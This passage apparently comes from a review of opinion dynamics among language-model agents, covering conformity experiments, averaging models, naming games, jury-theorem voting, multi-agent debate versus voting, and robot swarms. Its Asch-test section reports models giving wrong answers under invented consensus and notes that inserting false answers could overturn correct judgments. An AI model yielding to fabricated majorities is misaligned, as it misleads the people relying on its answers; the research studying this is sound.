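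The wording of the prompt may account for some of Phi-3's refusals. The question in the prompt was "Do we add w to the list?", with the proposed word in place of w. A model that took this literally would answer no if the word was already on the list, and the program counted that answer as an error. De Nobili and colleagues did not test other wordings. Even so, the same change in temperature had opposite effects on two models given the same prompt, so no general formula can convert sampling temperature into conformity strength.

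### Drift in exchanges about facts

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured influence using credences, the probabilities that models assign to a claim being true, rather than yes-or-no answers. The eight models had between 0.5 and 9 billion parameters. Of the 45 claims, 15 were true, 15 were popular falsehoods, such as the claim that goldfish have a three-second memory, and 15 were unsettled.

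Each trial began with a chat history in which the model had already stated a credence, for example 20%. The next message reported a peer's credence, for example 80%, and the model then gave a revised credence. Dhayalkar calculated this answer from the probabilities the model gave to each digit, which removed the randomness of sampling. Seven starting credences, seven peer credences, four wordings and 45 claims gave 8,820 exchanges per model. Each model also had 315 control trials with no peer message, which brought the total for eight models to 73,080.

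Averaging would always put the revised credence between the two positions, but between 22% and 68% of revisions fell outside that range, depending on the model. Models also changed their answers when no peer spoke. After allowing for this drift, Dhayalkar still found 4% to 38% of revisions outside the range. These results rule out DeGroot's rule and bounded confidence as exact descriptions.

Between 5% and 24% of revisions moved away from a peer whose position differed by at least 30 percentage points. Dhayalkar calls this repulsion, but some of it may be drift that would have happened without the peer. For example, a model that starts at 20% on a false claim and would have fallen to 10% alone also appears to move away from a peer at 80%. Experiments on people need a control group for the same reason.

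The next table shows how two agents' average credence, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed in an exchange, and what larger groups came to believe.

| Model | Revisions outside the range, beyond own drift | Average shift, true claims | Average shift, false claims | Groups' final view of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 38.0% | +0.229 | +0.248 | believe |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 10.2% | +0.100 | +0.096 | believe |
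| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.5% | +0.003 | −0.070 | reject |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.7% | +0.069 | −0.025 | mostly believe |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.0% | +0.102 | −0.015 | mostly believe |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.9% | +0.107 | −0.040 | reject |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.7% | +0.187 | −0.088 | reject |
| Mistral 7B | 8.5% | +0.050 | −0.084 | reject |

The two smallest models became more confident in true and false claims alike, so they were agreeing with whatever claim was under discussion. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B are harder to explain, because their confidence in false claims fell slightly on average, but their groups ended up believing those claims. The average weights every combination of positions equally, whereas a group passes through only some of them. The group runs also covered just four claims, and only two of those that the real agents discussed were false. The models might divide differently on a larger set of false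 claims.

For the largest groups, Dhayalkar simulated 10,000 agents that followed the measured revisions for 30 rounds on 27 networks. Network connectivity explained none of the variation in the final average. In groups of 12 real agents, changing the network moved the final credence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

The paper's title claims more than this result supports. In DeGroot's theory, if influence is mutual and equal, connectivity determines how fast a group agrees but not which opinion it settles on. The stronger evidence against the theory is that starting opinions stopped affecting the outcome for the most biased models. Groups of the two smallest Qwen models settled on the same opinion whether their initial average was 0.3 or 0.7.

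### Speed from the network, destination from the bias

In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, the network did predict how fast agents agreed, though not what they agreed on. Twenty copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash exchanged messages for 80 rounds about subjects such as bitcoin, veganism and remote work. Theory predicts that disagreement halves every

ln 2 / (−ln|λ₂|)

rounds, where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value of the table of weights. The measured halving times closely matched this formula. But when the same theory had to predict whether agents would end up for, neutral or against, it was right 32% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. On bitcoin, many groups that began mostly in favour turned against it, while groups that began against it tended to stay there. On veganism the bias ran the other way.

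A small addition to DeGroot's rule can produce both results. Suppose each agent takes most of its new opinion from its usual weighted average and a small part c from an opinion b that every copy of the model favours:

new opinion = (1 − c) × (weighted average) + c × b.

The difference between agents is then multiplied by about (1 − c)|λ₂| each round, while the group's overall position moves a fraction c of the remaining distance to b. With c = 0.05 and λ₂ = 0.8, disagreement halves about every 2.5 rounds, close to the 3.1 rounds predicted without bias. The group's position takes about 13.5 rounds to get halfway to b, but after 80 rounds it has gone 98% of the way. The first few rounds therefore look like nearly perfect averaging, even though the initial opinions hardly affect where the group ends up.

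However, matching the halving time does not prove influence. Agents were prompted to give their own previous opinion a set weight, usually 60% or 80%. Agents that gave it 80% and gave b the other 20%, ignoring everyone else, would also halve their disagreement about every three rounds. Groups with more connections agreed faster, which is better evidence of influence.

The network can also affect the outcome, depending on the model and on what the agents see. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) had 100 agents debate in pairs whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts have been replaced. Half the agents strongly agreed at the start and half strongly disagreed, and the researchers varied how much agents were linked to others on their own side. With Llama 3.2 3B, mixed networks moved quickly towards agreement with the statement,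 while networks with links only within each side remained fragmented. With Gemma 3 4B, the population stayed split in half on every network.

Cau and colleagues then told one agent in each debate how its neighbours' opinions were distributed. Gemma's agents began to change their opinions, and the outcome now depended heavily on the network. Even a 10% minority in favour grew substantially on the most mixed network, while the 90% against stayed opposed on more segregated ones. This comparison is especially useful because only the information about neighbours changed, while the model, subject and networks stayed the same. El and colleagues, whose agents also exchanged arguments, report consistent differences between networks on the same question too.

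### Influence without a shared preference

If agents start with different opinions and have no reason to prefer any of them, a common bias cannot explain why they agree. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) created this situation with meaningless five-letter labels such as "fmhja". Each group contained eight copies of a large model, eight of a medium one and eight of a small one, all from one family. An agent could remember the last 20 labels it had heard. Each model had its own label, which filled its copies' memories at the start. In each interaction, a speaker chose a label and a listener added it to memory. The prompt offered no reward and did not mention agreement.

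In all seven families, including GPT-5, Claude 5, Gemini and Qwen 3.5, groups most often settled on the strongest model's label. In groups of 12 copies of a larger model and 12 of a smaller one, the larger model's label won 67% of the time with GPT-5 and Gemma 4, 81% with Claude 5 and 83% with Qwen 3.5. For three models of similar size from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, which is not clearly different from an equal chance.

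Minegishi and colleagues attribute larger models' advantage to how consistently they repeat the majority label in their memory. If an agent's memory holds 14 copies of one label and six of others, the agent could repeat the most common label 70% of the time, matching its share of the memory, or nearly always. Larger models came closer to always repeating it, so their agents kept spreading their original label for longer, while the smaller models' agents switched. In the voter model, agents that are slower to change also have more influence, for a similar reason. One side in that model would have to be about four times slower to change than the other to win 81% of the time from an even start.

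This is the clearest evidence in these experiments of influence between language-model agents. It also shows that strong conformity and strong influence can occur together. A model that closely follows its own memory is hard to influence as long as that memory contains mostly its own label.

A second kind of control removes the other agents' opinions from the prompt. Liu (2026), in *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, had copies of GPT-4o with different personas assess gender stereotypes in occupations, and measured how much each agent's answers shifted between rounds. Receiving the others' average reduced the shift to 80% of its level in isolated agents. The shift was 98% of that level with communication switched off, and 108% when irrelevant Wikipedia text replaced the others' views. The effect disappeared as soon as the program removed the peer information from the prompt. But the message containing the average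 also repeated each agent's own previous answer and specified how much weight to give it, so Liu treats the 20% reduction as an upper limit on the effect of peers.

Removing prior knowledge doesn't make every model follow the same rule. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave groups of five identical agents a neutral, fictional subject, "What kind of person is Noah?", and fitted DeGroot's averaging rule to 20 rounds of discussion. The sum of squared errors was 0.009 for DeepSeek V3 and 1.10 for Mistral Large. The rule described DeepSeek's discussions very well, though any averaging rule fits easily once agents agree and stop changing their opinions.

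### Biases that appear only in interaction

So far, a bias has meant a preference that an agent would show by itself. Flint et al. found that a group can develop a preference its members lack, or reverse the one they have. Their agents played a naming game in pairs. At each meeting, both agents chose one of two words at the same time, and each gained 100 points if the words matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five meetings. The researchers used eleven pairs of socially loaded words and four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B. They defined an agent's individual bias as its preference before its first meeting, when its memory was empty.

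In groups of 24, interaction sometimes strengthened that initial preference. In other cases, agents with no initial preference settled on one word much more often than the other. Some groups chose the word their members had at first disfavoured. Llama, for example, preferred "straight" to "gay" when its memory was empty, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". For "her" and "his", all four models began with nearly the same preference, but Phi-4 and QwQ-32B groups usually chose "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups usually chose "his".

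Individually neutral agents can produce a biased group. Suppose an agent with an empty memory picks A or B with equal probability, and afterwards remembers only the last word it heard. After hearing A, it says A 90% of the time, but after hearing B, it says B only 70% of the time. If a share a of the group last heard A, the share that says A next is 0.9a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.6a. Starting from one half, this share rises to 0.6, then 0.66, and eventually to 0.75. Testing the agents alone with empty memories would not reveal this bias, because it lies in how they respond to one another.

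Larger groups were more predictable. When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", 60% of groups of three settled on "African", as did 72% of groups of ten, 98% of groups of 100 and practically all groups of 1,000. A few chance choices at the start can fill every agent's memory with either word in a small group, but these largely cancel out in a large one, where even a slight average tendency decides the result. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

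Flint et al. extracted each model's word probabilities for all 1,365 possible memories and used them to simulate the agents, because querying a model for every choice in such large groups would have been too expensive. Direct runs with the models closely matched the simulations. The main patterns also held under changes in memory length, rewards and sampling temperature.

### Why the studies seem to conflict

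De Marzo and colleagues found that agents conform strongly, whereas De Nobili found that they mostly follow their own preference. The experiments differed in several ways.

| Study | Options | What an agent sees | Memory and reward | Main influence on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Marzo and colleagues, letter experiment | two neutral letters | everyone's choice | none | the current majority |
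| De Nobili | yes or no | four neighbours | none | preference for one word |
| Dhayalkar | credence in a claim | one peer | own previous figure | the model's drift |
| Flint et al. | two loaded words | one partner's choice | five meetings, points for matching | uneven response to memory |
| Minegishi and colleagues | three meaningless labels | one speaker's label | 20 labels, no reward | the strongest model |

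The choice of labels probably explains much of the first conflict. When a model strongly prefers a word, influence from other agents can do little to change its answer, and using neutral letters as labels removes most of that preference. In De Marzo and colleagues' later study, even agents running Llama 3.1 8B, which De Nobili also tested, could maintain a majority against the model's bias on some subjects.

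The number of visible agents also matters, because an agent on a grid may mostly see neighbors who hold the minority opinion. In pairwise games, agents rely on their memory of past interactions instead of seeing a crowd, and a reward for matching gives them a reason to repeat what worked before. But the reward isn't necessary for agreement, since Minegishi and colleagues observed agreement without one.

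The letter experiment and the naming game seem to show opposite effects of group size because they measured different things. De Marzo and colleagues tested whether a group would become unanimous in the letter experiment, and large groups of some models did not. Flint et al. mainly tested which word a group would choose in the naming game, and the choice became more predictable in large groups. Large Llama groups in the naming game also failed to agree on two of the eleven pairs.

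The most important gap in the evidence for bias is the lack of tests on large, recent models. De Nobili, Dhayalkar, and Cau and colleagues tested only models with at most 9 billion parameters. The four models Flint et al. studied are larger but date from 2024 and early 2025, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is about as old. Stronger models followed majorities more closely in both the letter experiment and the work of Minegishi and colleagues, so they may not share the small J found in Llama 3.1 8B.

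Some related tests include newer models. Minegishi and colleagues used GPT-5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Liu repeated part of the GPT-4o experiment on Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Both models' answers became more consistent, but most of the change in DeepSeek came from the required answer format. None of these studies repeats the grid measurement or the exchanges about facts on the strongest models of late 2026. De Nobili's method needs only the models' replies, while Dhayalkar's needs word probabilities that companies often don't fully release for such models.

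## Whether agreement makes a group's decision better

The basic update rules don't specify which answer is correct. Copying and unbiased conformity treat both options alike, so swapping the labels "yes" and "no" at the start would only swap them at the end. An averaging agent moves towards an estimate because of who holds it or how close it is to the agent's own, whether or not it is true. These rules can predict how fast a group agrees, but not whether it agrees on the truth. To predict accuracy, a modeller has to link opinions to facts, for example by assuming that agents start out right more often than wrong, or that agents who are right are harder to sway.

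### Voting and copying

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 how accurate a majority vote is. Suppose an odd number n of voters choose between two options, and each is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Condorcet's jury theorem states that this probability rises towards 1 as the group grows, provided p is above ½. Eleven voters who are each right 60% of the time are right together about 75% of the time, and 101 such voters about 98%. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right 25% of the time, and adding voters makes it worse.

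The theorem depends on voters judging independently. Eleven copies of a voter who is right 60% of the time all make the same mistakes, so their majority is also right only 60% of the time. Partial dependence also limits a majority's accuracy. Suppose that half the time all eleven voters repeat the same source, and the other half they judge independently. If the source and each voter are right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time, and adding voters could never raise this above 80%.

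Discussion can also remove the advantage of voting. The table is for eleven agents who all hear one another, update one at a time and start with independent opinions, each with a 60% chance of being right.

| How the group decides | Probability that it is right |
|---|---|
| Vote on the initial opinions | 75% |
| Copy one another until all agree | 60% |
| Follow the majority of the others, keeping one's own opinion if tied, until all agree | 75% |

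In the voter model, copying leads the group to the right answer with probability 60%, because the expected share of each opinion never changes. Following the majority gives the same answer as a vote, but the group loses information about how sure it should be. If the two options were equally likely to be right beforehand and the initial split is 6 to 5, the majority is right with probability 60%. If the split is 10 to 1, the probability is over 97%. After everyone has followed the majority, both groups are unanimous, and an observer can't tell which is more likely to be right.

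### When averaging finds the truth

Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson studied how groups estimate a quantity in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2010). They assume that each agent's initial estimate equals the truth plus an independent error that averages zero, and that agents then follow DeGroot's rule. They found that as the group grows, its consensus approaches the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential agent shrinks to zero.

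The reason is that the consensus is a weighted average of the initial estimates. If agent i has influence sᵢ, and each error has variance σ², the variance of the consensus is

σ²(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²).

With equal influence this is σ²/n, which approaches zero as the group grows. If everybody, including a popular commentator, gives half of their weight to the commentator, the commentator's influence is one half in a group of any size. If individual estimates have a typical error of 100, a group of 10,000 has a typical error of 1 with equal influence, but at least 50 when everybody gives half of their weight to the commentator.

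Less extreme inequality in influence also reduces accuracy. In the earlier network of 900 agents with 4 contacts and 100 agents with 64, suppose each agent gives part of its weight to itself and divides the rest equally among its contacts. Influence is then proportional to the number of contacts, and the group of 1,000 is only as accurate as 236 agents with equal influence. This is the same effective size that determined how long the network takes to agree in the voter model. Hubs therefore speed up agreement but make the group less accurate.

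Golub and Jackson's condition does not protect a group from shared errors. If the members' estimates are 20 too high on average, a group in which nobody has much influence will agree on a figure 20 too high. A group can also agree on a wrong answer when a shared bias affects its members throughout the discussion, as in the exchanges in which small language models adopted popular falsehoods.

### Experiments on crowds

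The results of two well-known experiments seem to conflict on whether influence improves people's estimates. Jan Lorenz and colleagues ran the first, published in 2011 as *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*. They asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve, to estimate quantities such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy. The students answered each question five times. Between answers, some saw the others' estimates, some saw only the average, and some saw nothing. Seeing other estimates narrowed the range of estimates and made students more confident, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate.

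An identity from statistics explains how the range can narrow without any gain in accuracy:

(average estimate − truth)² = average of (estimate − truth)² − variance of the estimates.

Suppose the truth is 100 and four people estimate 70, 90, 120 and 160. Their average is 110, and their root-mean-square error is about 35. If they all move halfway to the average, their estimates become 90, 100, 115 and 135. The root-mean-square error falls to about 20, but the average is still 110. If they keep moving toward the average until they agree, all four will say 110, which is still 10 too high, so their agreement would be a misleading measure of certainty.

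In the second experiment, *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola found that social influence could make a group's average estimate more accurate. More than 1,300 people took part online, mostly in networks of 40. They estimated quantities such as the calories in a plate of food, saw the average of their neighbours' estimates and revised their own twice. In decentralised networks, where everybody had the same number of neighbours, the group's average moved towards the truth. In centralised networks, where one person was connected to everybody, it moved towards that person's estimate, which helped only if that estimate was good.

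The decentralised groups improved because people with more accurate estimates revised them less. In an averaging model, as in the voter model, an agent's influence is inversely proportional to how readily it changes its opinion. Suppose the correct answer is 100. Half of a group starts at 100 and moves 10% of the way towards the group's average in each round, while the other half starts at 140 and moves 40% of the way. The average starts at 120, but the group eventually agrees on 108.

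The two results are therefore compatible. Influence narrows the range of opinion in both, and whether it also moves the average towards the truth depends on who resists it. A modest shift would also have been hard to detect in Lorenz and colleagues' small groups. Neither experiment supports a general rule that discussion makes crowds wiser. If the people who know least are the most stubborn, influence will make the average less accurate.

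### Debate or vote

In a multi-agent debate, several language-model agents answer a question separately, read one another's answers and answer again, usually for two to five rounds. A vote on the final answers then decides the group's answer. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of the discussion from that of the vote.

In their mathematical model, each agent keeps a weight for every possible answer and picks each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself. For example, five agents might each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so that each is right with probability 0.6. If three of the five answer correctly, the weights become 6 and 4, and the probability stays at 0.6. If four do, it rises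 to 0.7, and if two do, it falls to 0.5.

Let S be an agent's total weight, p its probability of being right and n the number of answers it reads. On average np of those answers are right, so its expected new probability is

(Sp + np)/(S + n) = p.

The agent's belief in the right answer is therefore a martingale, meaning that debate neither raises nor lowers it on average. This holds only if the agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it hears, as it does when copies of one model all read one another.

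A vote taken after the debate can be less accurate than one taken before it. In the example, the five agents' vote is right 68% of the time if they vote immediately, 67% after one round of debate, and about 65% after many rounds. The vote gets worse because reading the same answers makes the agents more likely to err together, although no agent becomes less accurate on average.

Choi and colleagues tested groups of five on seven sets of questions, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, logic, common sense and judgments of which reply people prefer. The table shows average accuracy.

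| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Everyone reads everyone, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Everyone reads everyone, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| A central agent combines the answers, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

The simple vote did best with both models. Longer debates did worse than shorter ones, and debates run through a central agent did worse than a single agent. The results were closer with the larger model, Qwen2.5 32B, which scored 94.3% on school mathematics with voting and 94.0% with the best debate.

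The individual tests also show when voting improves accuracy. On arithmetic, one Qwen agent was right 81% of the time, and a vote of five agents was right 99% of the time. Condorcet's formula gives only 95%, probably because it doesn't account for wrong answers to a sum being spread over many numbers, which means they seldom win a vote. On professional medicine, one agent and the vote were both right 79% of the time, although the formula gives 93% for the vote. This is probably because copies of one model miss the same medical questions, like the eleven copies of one voter.

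Debate can make agents less accurate. After three rounds, the Qwen agents' accuracy on arithmetic was only 67%, well below that of one agent working alone. If debate left each agent's chance of being right unchanged, as the theory implies, a group that had come to agree would be right about 81% of the time. The agents seem to have talked one another out of correct answers on these problems.

Choi and colleagues then changed the procedure to protect correct answers. When the program stopped agents from abandoning a correct answer, Qwen's average rose to between 82% and 84%, but this is possible only if the program is given the correct answers in advance. As a practical substitute, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. This raised the average to about 75%, above ordinary debate but still below the simple vote.

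### When debate can beat a vote

The martingale result assumes that an agent counts answers without judging the reasons for them. Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, start from a different assumption. In their model, an agent is unsure how to interpret the question and treats each response as evidence about the right interpretation. They prove that debate beats an initial vote under several conditions:

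- The right interpretation leads to correct answers more often than any other.
- The question itself fits the right interpretation best.
- No agent rules out the right interpretation in advance.
- Responses are independent once the interpretation is fixed.
- At least one initial response comes from the right interpretation.

A small calculation shows why their result differs from Choi and colleagues'. Suppose one agent gives a correct argument and four give wrong ones. If agents rarely produce the correct argument without understanding the question, the correct one might be 20 times as likely under the right interpretation as under the wrong one. If the wrong arguments are vague, each might be only twice as likely under the wrong interpretation. An agent that starts undecided then favours the right interpretation by 20 to 2⁴, or 20 to 16, although that interpretation would lose a vote by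 four to one. But if every argument is three times as likely under its own interpretation, the odds are 27 to 1 against the right one, and debate gives the same wrong answer as a vote. One correct response is therefore enough only if agents can tell that it is better than the others.

There is some evidence that discussion can improve a group's decision. When El and colleagues had agents exchange arguments about mathematics problems, the majority answer changed from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong.

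In Hu and colleagues' own measurements, debate had only a small advantage over voting. They compared the two methods, using seven agents for each, in 22 combinations of model and test. Debate did better in 15 and voting in six, with one tie. Averaged over all 22, debate led by 0.3 percentage points, far less than the standard error of most individual results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model they tested, did better with debate on all six tests, by about 2 points on average. Llama 3.1 8B did nearly 8 points worse with debate on one set of reasoning questions.

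On JudgeBench, which asks for the better of two answers, the number of correct agents in each group of seven varied widely at first. By the second round, most groups had either seven correct agents or none. The debate produced agreement on nearly every question, but even the best model's groups were wrong on about a third of them, so someone who saw only the final answers could not have used unanimity to tell which groups were right.

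*MoLaCE* (2025) uses the same kind of model and similarly concludes that debate can strengthen a correct hypothesis when responses are diverse, but entrenches shared errors when responses are correlated.

Requiring more agreement doesn't seem to help either. In *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), groups of three to seven agents decided by majority or by unanimity, and the choice of rule changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points. On one test of general knowledge, a group of seven deciding by majority was right 92.6% of the time, compared with 90.8% for one agent, but generated nearly six times as much text. On questions about legal contracts, every group did worse than one agent.

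### Confidence and diversity

A second way to break the martingale is to give confident agents more weight. In the five-agent example, suppose the three agents who are right report a confidence of 8 out of 10 and the two who are wrong report 5. If each answer adds its confidence divided by 10, instead of 1, the weights of the right and wrong answers go from 3 and 2 to 5.4 and 3, and the probability of a correct answer rises from 60% to 64%. If the confidence scores are swapped, the probability falls from 60% to 56%. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* that the expected belief in the right answer rises if more confident answers are more often correct.

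Language models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained them to report confidence scores that matched how often they were right, and to use one another's scores. They also generated ten candidate answers and started with five that included as many different ones as possible. This raised the chance of at least one correct starting answer from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5 7B, and from 74% to 90% for Llama 3.1 8B.

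Selecting for variety discards useful information about how common each answer was. Suppose six of the ten answers are right and the other four are wrong in different ways. A vote of all ten would pick the right answer. The selected five would contain one right answer and four different wrong ones, so a vote would tie and the debaters would have to identify the right answer on its merits.

| Method, averaged over eight reported test scores | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
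|---|---|---|
| Vote of five | 72.6% | 68.1% |
| Ordinary debate | 69.1% | 66.5% |
| Varied start, trained to combine answers without confidence | 73.1% | 69.3% |
| Varied start, trained to use confidence | 75.1% | 70.6% |

The full method beat voting by about 2.5 points with both models, but it required extra training that the voting agents did not have. The third row is a fairer comparison and suggests that confidence itself added 1 to 2 points. The evidence for diversity alone is weaker. In ordinary debates, the correlation between the variety of starting answers and the gain from debating was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

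Agents can also use confidence to decide whether to debate at all. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a leading agent answers first and consults others only if the probabilities behind its answer suggest that it is unsure. On 500 mathematics problems, the two models tested were right about 86% of the time when they were most certain and 51% when they were least certain. The next table gives the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash on these problems.

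| Method | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80.0% | 700 |
| Vote of seven | 86.4% | 5,200 |
| Debate among three, two rounds | 74.8% | 11,800 |
| Debate only when the leader is unsure | 87.2% | 1,100 |

The 0.8-point lead over voting amounts to four problems and could easily be chance. The reduction in computation is much clearer, since the selective method generated about a fifth as many tokens (word fragments) as the vote. Ordinary debate made Gemini less accurate here, whereas it had helped the same model on all of Hu and colleagues' tests. The experiments used different questions, group sizes and numbers of rounds, so it isn't clear which of these mattered.

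Chuan He found in *Minority Sentinel* (2026) that when three different models disagreed, the minority was right about one time in four, so always siding with the minority would be a mistake. A small program trained on records of debates did better by overturning the majority only in selected cases, and 81% of those reversals were correct.

Voting remains the better default for questions with a short list of possible answers, because it takes less computation and debate has no consistent advantage over it. But the models in the comparisons by Choi, Hu, Zhu, Yoa and their colleagues date from 2024 and early 2025. A model that is better at recognising a sound argument should gain more from debate, so these results may understate how much debate can help the strongest models of late 2026.

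### Agents that abandon correct answers

Debate can help only if agents who are right do not give in too easily. The psychologist Solomon Asch tested this in people by asking them to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. His participants went along with the actors on about 32% of these trials, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026).

In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) adapted the test for twelve open models that can interpret images, with 3 to 34 billion parameters. A model had to say which of two lines, colours or groups of dots matched a reference. The researchers used only images that the model always judged correctly when it saw no other answers. They then put as many as ten wrong answers from supposed participants in the prompt.

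In people, the error rate usually levels off at 30% to 40% once three or four others have given the wrong answer. Most of the models kept conforming more as that number grew, and some ended up giving the wrong answer nearly every time. Conformity dropped markedly when about a fifth of the answers shown were correct, and almost disappeared when half were. Models conformed more on harder images, and most also conformed more when they were told that the other participants would see their answer. They conformed more to scientists and judges than to children or chatbots. Greater confidence in the correct answer did not consistently reduce conformity.

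Giving in to a unanimous group can be rational. If you are right 95% of the time and three independent witnesses, each as reliable as you, all contradict you, you are probably wrong. In these tests, however, the witnesses are neither independent nor reliable, and the model has no way to check. The tests show that someone who can insert false answers into the discussion could overturn a correct judgment. Collecting each agent's answer before showing it any others would guard against this. The tests don't show that ordinary groups of these models would get such images wrong. If the agents had first answered separately, all of them would have been right, and there would have been no wrong majority to follow.

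Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, asked leading models the same question many times, with and without an invented consensus, and found that these newer models still conformed to the consensus.

### Robots that advertise better options for longer

Engineers can make agreement track quality by building quality into the update rule. Gabriele Valentini, Heiko Hamann and Marco Dorigo did this for robot swarms in *Self-Organized Collective Decision Making* (2014), which introduced the weighted voter model. The swarm has to choose the better of two sites:

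1. A robot visits the site it currently favours and measures its quality.
2. It returns and broadcasts its opinion to nearby robots, for longer if the site is better.
3. It then adopts the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour that is broadcasting, and starts again.

The better site has more robots broadcasting in its favour at any moment, so other robots are more likely to copy that opinion, and no robot needs to compare the sites.

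A simplified version shows how much this matters. Suppose every robot hears every other and all reconsider equally often, but a robot is r times as likely to copy a given supporter of the better site as a given supporter of the worse one. If i of N robots favour the better site at the start, the swarm chooses it with probability

(1 − r⁻ⁱ)/(1 − r⁻ᴺ).

For r = 1.1 and an even start, this probability is 62% for 10 robots, 92% for 50 and 99% for 100. In the ordinary voter model, it would be 50% for a swarm of any size. A slight advantage in each encounter becomes nearly decisive in a large swarm because it accumulates over many encounters, while the effects of chance largely cancel out.

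This accuracy takes time. In later work with swarms of 100 small robots, Valentini and co-workers also tried having each robot adopt the majority opinion among its neighbours, which was faster but less accurate. The simplified version suggests why. If only 40 of 100 robots start out favouring the better site, copying with r = 1.1 still leads the swarm to that site 98% of the time. Under majority following, the better site's 10% advantage in broadcasting is too small to make up for starting with 40 robots against 60, so the swarm quickly settles on the worse site.

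Opinion dynamics works as a decision method here because the robots keep measuring the sites and the rule bases influence on those measurements. Language-model agents in a debate get no new evidence unless they can look something up, run a test or check an argument.

### Teams that divide the work

A team of AI agents can also work together without deciding anything by agreement. Suppose dozens of agents divide a long mathematical proof among themselves, and a computer program checks every step they submit. The project's state is the set of statements proved so far and those still to prove, which the mean opinion m does not describe. Whether a step is valid does not depend on how many agents believe it.

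If a program can reliably recognise a valid proof, a group needs only one member to find it, rather than a majority. Suppose each of 50 agents has a 5% chance of proving a step, independently of the others. A majority would almost never be right, but the chance that at least one agent succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. This chance depends on the attempts being independent, since agents that all try the same flawed approach will all fail. Even then, the checker will reject their wrong answer, however many of them agree on it.

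Opinion models may still describe parts of such a project. For example, agents may copy one another's choice of approach and abandon a promising one too soon. Someone must also judge whether the formal statement that the computer checks expresses the intended theorem. The checker cannot determine this, so a group could agree on the wrong answer.
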